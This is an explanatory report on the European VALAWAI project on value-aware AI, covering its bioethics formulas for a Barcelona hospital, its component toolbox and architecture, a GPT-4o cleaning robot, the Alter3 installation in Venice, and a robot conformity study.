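After months of discussion with three doctors, the team had equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but these reflected only those three doctors' views. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman et al., 2024) therefore describes a study that other hospitals could repeat. The team planned to use 75 real cases to create about 150 realistic ones, each with a potential conflict of values. Ten doctors and nurses would judge the cases, with three people judging each one. They would first predict how an action would change the patient's condition. Then, without seeing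 the diagnosis, they would mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle.

A search algorithm would then try arithmetic formulas and keep the ones that best matched the answers, with a penalty for complexity. An advantage of short formulas is that doctors can read them and object to them. The published rules for building formulas, presumably by mistake, allow the participant's own answer as an input, so a formula that simply repeated the answer would fit perfectly. The paper contains no results, and Osman still described the study as ongoing in her 2025 overview.

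A protocol is a set of rules that permit, require or forbid actions. If an action promotes a value in some situation, a rule that permits the action there is aligned with the value, a rule that requires it is at least as well aligned, and a rule that forbids it works against the value. To assess a whole protocol, Osman proposes a multi-objective Markov decision process, a model of successive decisions with uncertain outcomes and a separate score for each value. She reports no scores for any real protocol.

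In May 2025, just after this period, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) moved from assessing protocols to writing them. Its algorithm learns from labelled cases how well each action serves each principle. For every type of patient, it discards an action if another serves one principle better and the rest at least as well. A user picks one of the remaining actions, and the protocol makes it obligatory.

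Such a protocol can still conflict with one of the four principles, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that it is aligned with all of them by construction. For example, if one treatment scores 0.9 on beneficence and −0.8 on autonomy, and another scores 0.3 on both, neither is better on both principles, so the method keeps both treatments. A user could then make the first one compulsory even though it overrides what patients want. The team left tests on Hospital del Mar's protocols to future work.

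### The five objectives in March 2025

The framework for moral decisions was the most developed on paper. Researchers including Luis Marcos Vidal and Clara Pretus added a contract-based model of moral cognition to its calculation of alignment, and CORDIS lists two preprints on the model from 2024. The model evaluates an action by whether the agent can justify it to others, whereas the alignment calculation measures how much the action promotes a value. A doctor might justify a painful treatment to a patient who wanted it, regardless of its score for non-maleficence. In their summary of the model, the partners don't explain what a machine should do when the two approaches conflict.

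The partners had also defined the architecture, but they had not yet shown that it works in the three domains. The Ghent robot runs on a conversation manager and GPT-4, the immigration study analyzes a network, and the medical papers are about formulas. None of this work describes a C2 layer that monitors a workspace and changes its decision. The simulated recommender comes closest, since its designers arranged its modules in the three layers, but it doesn't deliberate about its own recommendations.

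The consortium had the fewest results on the harmful effects of existing AI. It had approval from an ethics committee and was working with an ethics adviser, but was still setting up the experiments at the time of the period report.

For the toolbox, the same report mentions some initial tools, a proposed software architecture and continuing work on prototypes. On 12 December 2024, CSIC registered ValueAlignment, a software library for calculating value alignment, as its intellectual property.

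## April 2025 to December 2026: the final phase

No public source confirms whether VALAWAI has formally ended. The planned 48 months would have run out on 30 September 2026, but in early December 2026 CORDIS listed neither an end date nor a status for the project. There is also no sign of an extension, a closing event or a final report. The missing report means little, because the consortium would have had only two months to write and publish it.

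An undated European Innovation Council profile describes the project as nearing its final phase, with three tasks left: consolidating the toolbox, validating value-aware AI in real-world settings, and building a community around value engineering. CORDIS listed the same 13 deliverables in December 2025 and May 2026, including a second version of the toolbox and a first version of the medical tools.

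### The toolbox as released

Each component of the toolbox is a self-contained program that does one job in one of the architecture's three layers. Its name starts with the layer, as in "C0_voice_to_text". According to VALAWAI's *Component Specification*, the source code of every component is public on GitHub, mostly under the GPLv3 licence, which lets anyone use and change the software but requires anyone who distributes it to share their code on the same terms. Each component runs in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs, and comes with a file describing the messages it can send and receive. The example component in the specification receives a recording and sends out a transcript, its language and an estimate of its accuracy.

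When a component starts, it sends this description to the Master of VALAWAI, the program that passes on all messages. The Master compares the description with those of the components already running and connects any whose message formats match. VALAWAI points out that the components can run on different computers, but that the Master is a single point of failure.

The check covers the format of a message but not its meaning, so developers still have to read the documentation. If one component rates comfort from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and another treats 1 as worst and 5 as best, the formats match and the Master would presumably connect them.

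C2 components, which do the reflecting, can also monitor the rest of the system by receiving copies of messages that other components exchange, with the sender, recipient and time. To change a decision, a C2 component would have to send an objection to a C1 component built to act on it.

An outside developer can combine existing components, replace one, or write a new one using VALAWAI's tutorial. VALAWAI describes nine C2 components. Two are the calculators from the IIIA group's earlier work, and four rate medical treatments for autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence. Of the other three, one measures how compatible several values are, one detects moral foundations in tweets about immigration, and one uses a language model to comment on a dialogue based on a list of values. Someone building a hiring tool could reuse the calculators and perhaps the language model, but would have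 to write most of the value judgements from scratch.

The four medical components work together in VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment Planner Demonstration*, which anyone can run on their own computer. The user enters a patient's condition, chooses a treatment, and states what condition the patient should be in afterwards. A C1 component checks whether the treatment follows the hospital's NIT protocol, and the C2 components rate it for the four principles. (The instructions give the wrong port number for the doctor's screen, so a user who follows them ends up at the control page of the messaging software.)

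The doctor supplies the forecast, so one who is too hopeful about a treatment will probably get too high a score for beneficence. The demonstration also leaves out the most distinctive part of the architecture, the correction of C1 components' decisions by C2 components. No C1 component makes a decision here, and the C2 components rate the doctor's plan and send their ratings straight to the doctor's screen.

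### Use in hospitals

DeepSync's undated interview with Steels includes the sentence "Hospitals are already using prototypes to support decision-making." This is the article's wording, not a direct quotation. The article mentions the 2025 Venice Biennale, so it almost certainly dates from 2025 or later.

The project's papers and deliverables don't support the statement if it means that doctors use the tools to treat patients. According to the period report, the medical use case was at the stage of data collection and tool design in March 2025, and Osman describes the system for Hospital del Mar as still in development in her chapter from that year. The team had published no results from the doctors' study and no tests on the hospital's own protocols. CORDIS lists a release of medical tools, but the public demonstration's own description calls it a simplified version of the use case.

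A weaker reading could be true, since doctors at Hospital del Mar helped to design the tools and may well have tried early versions. But that would be only one hospital, and trying a prototype is very different from relying on it in patient care. Steels is more careful in the interview, where he says the project is providing tools to help doctors weigh their options.

### Osman's definition and the proposal

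Osman defines value-aware AI as AI that identifies values, abides by them and explains behaviour in terms of them. Her chapter came out in 2025 and went online as a free preprint that December, but she had given a talk with the same title in 2024.

Identifying values is hard because AI papers often treat a value as just a label, such as "fairness". Osman's group represents a value as a tree, with an abstract idea at the top, more concrete ideas below it, and properties a computer can check at the bottom. For a hospital, fairness might branch into equal access and end in the gap between the waiting times of rich and poor patients. Another hospital might draw a different tree, so Osman wants the system to learn what a value means to the people concerned by asking them or observing what they do. The system must then combine their value systems into one for the group, or help them negotiate one.

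Abiding by values covers both a single agent's decisions and the norms of a group of agents. The research group's newer work includes agents that assess a norm against other agents' values as well as their own, and automated negotiators that consider fairness as well as their own gain.

Explanation is the least advanced of the three, and Osman calls research on it "underdeveloped". She hopes to base it on the trees, since a system that can identify which property an action changed can give at least part of a reason for the action. The explanations are partly for people's benefit. In a project on training firefighters, simulations are meant to show recruits which values their actions promote, because recruits already have their own values and values vary between fire departments.

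Osman's system abides by a human's values. The proposal's objective on CORDIS instead describes a component "performing the same function as human moral consciousness", which judges actions by its own value system and is only aware of its users' values.

The difference matters when the human's values are bad. Suppose a landlord who sees nothing wrong with ethnic discrimination wants help screening tenants. A system built to the proposal's wording could refuse because discrimination violates its own values. Taken literally, Osman's definition would require the system to comply, unless it followed the values of a wider group. Her chapter allows for collective value systems, but somebody would have to decide which group's values the system should follow.

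Osman's version is easier to test because her chapter mentions neither consciousness nor the workspace theory. An engineer could check a system for each of the three abilities regardless of how it was built. The chapter also makes explanation part of the definition, while the proposal only listed explainable AI among the project's wider goals. The European Innovation Council's current description of VALAWAI is close to Osman's wording and doesn't mention moral consciousness.

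### Language models and the pace of AI

The complaint in DeepSync's interview that AI advances faster than grant proposals applies only partly to VALAWAI. The medical team's formulas hardly depend on recent advances, but the robot researchers came to rely on language models. Language models also became a subject of study. CORDIS lists papers on the social values in them, and the 2026 list includes *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*. CORDIS also lists papers on models that detect values in images.

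The clearest example is a small wheeled robot from Ghent that simulates vacuum cleaning, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026). The robot, controlled by GPT-4o, turns on the spot and takes ten pictures. The model identifies people, pets and activities in them, reasons step by step about the values at stake and the time of day, and decides whether to clean, wait or return to the charger. It then writes a short explanation for the user. During cleaning, it keeps checking new pictures for signs that the robot should stop.

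In a living room, the robot put off cleaning while someone watched television, because of the noise, but started cleaning when the person was looking at a phone instead. It also held back when a dog was moving nearby, because the dog might get hurt or frightened. Abbo and colleagues present these as qualitative observations and took no measurements.

By Osman's standard, the robot makes a start on abiding by values and explaining itself, but does little to identify which values matter to its users. The researchers wrote cleanliness, comfort and safety into its instructions, and it never learned what this household cared about. They suggest adding the users' preferences later.

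The robot doesn't use the RGNW either. This is awkward for the project, because if a general-purpose model with a page of instructions can weigh quiet against clean floors, it is unclear what the architecture adds. The consortium argues in the period report that training on curated data isn't enough and that AI should be able to reflect on its behaviour and justify it in moral terms. Abbo and colleagues could have tested this by running the same robot with and without a C2 component, but they did not.

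The goal is therefore less dated than the plan for reaching it. Even the newer work dated quickly, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and much stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared. Abbo and colleagues had tried models that reason at greater length, but found them too slow for a robot that has to react in real time.

### Alter3 in Venice

From 10 May to 23 November 2025, Steels and the Japanese scientist and artist Takashi Ikegami showed an installation about machine awareness at the Venice Architecture Biennale. Its centrepiece was Alter3, a humanoid robot from the University of Tokyo. Visitors could talk to it in English, Italian, Japanese or Dutch, according to VUB (2025), the Brussels university where Steels is an emeritus professor. DeepSync reports hundreds of thousands of visitors.

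La Biennale di Venezia's *Am I a Strange Loop?* (2025) sets out the hypothesis, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that self-awareness arises when a system's outputs feed back into its inputs, so that it begins to model itself as an "I". Inside Alter3, separate agents handled vision, speech, the choice of actions and other functions. Ca' Foscari University of Venice's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Consciousness* (2025) explains that these agents communicated in ordinary human language, stored memories in it, and reached decisions by arguing with one another. The robot could also create and influence its own internal bodily states.

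Visitors were to decide for themselves whether the robot was self-aware. This is a weak test of the hypothesis, because a language model can talk fluently about itself with or without such a loop. A better experiment would have let visitors compare Alter3 with the loop switched on and off. Robophilosophy's *Alter3 in Venice* calls the robot impressive but denies that any language model can produce self-awareness. This dismisses the hypothesis too quickly, since the hypothesis concerns the whole system and not just the model inside it.

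The installation was also about self-awareness rather than values, VALAWAI's subject. VALAWAI was one of several funders, alongside Japanese research grants and the Flemish culture ministry. According to the project's own period report, people credit AI with intentions and values it doesn't have, which is a good reason to be wary of visitors' verdicts. The accompanying symposium on 6 September did cover the theory behind the project. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the scientists behind the workspace theory, spoke on whether machines could be conscious.

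A smaller study did include a comparison. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) sat 17 students and researchers at Ghent University in front of two talking robot heads. Both followed a script. When they described pictures, the "value-aware" robot related the scene to human life, saying for example how wonderful it is to have someone who cares for you, while the other commented on things like the pastel colours. Participants also chose the better of two keywords for each of 21 sets of images, heard the robots' choices, and could then change their answer.

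Participants could tell which robot was meant to be value-aware. They looked at it more and rated it as more loyal, but not more caring or fairer, and their answers showed no clear preference for its advice. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer about a quarter of the time. The keywords were deliberately ambiguous, so participants may have switched out of indifference as much as pressure. Pusceddu and colleagues see both a risk of manipulation and a chance to make people stop and think. Neither robot had any values, so the experiment shows how people respond to the appearance of value awareness, which a few scripted sentences were enough to create.

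### VALE 2026 and EVASAI

The VALE workshops are the main meeting of the community that the EIC profile mentions. After three editions at ECAI, the fourth took place in Bremen on 15–17 August 2026 as part of IJCAI-ECAI, a large international AI conference. Its organisers planned to publish the papers with Springer, as they had for earlier editions. VALE 2026 (2026) included generative AI and physical AI among its topics, neither of which was listed in VALE 2025's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* (2025).

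In 2025, the workshop's supporters were VALAWAI and VAE, a Spanish-funded project that had also helped to pay for Osman's chapter. For VALE 2026, *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* (2026) lists VALAWAI and a different Spanish-funded project, EVASAI. EVASAI has three related grant numbers, which suggests three cooperating teams. It has replaced VAE as the workshop's Spanish supporter, but it is unclear whether it will also maintain VALAWAI's toolbox or continue the work at Hospital del Mar.
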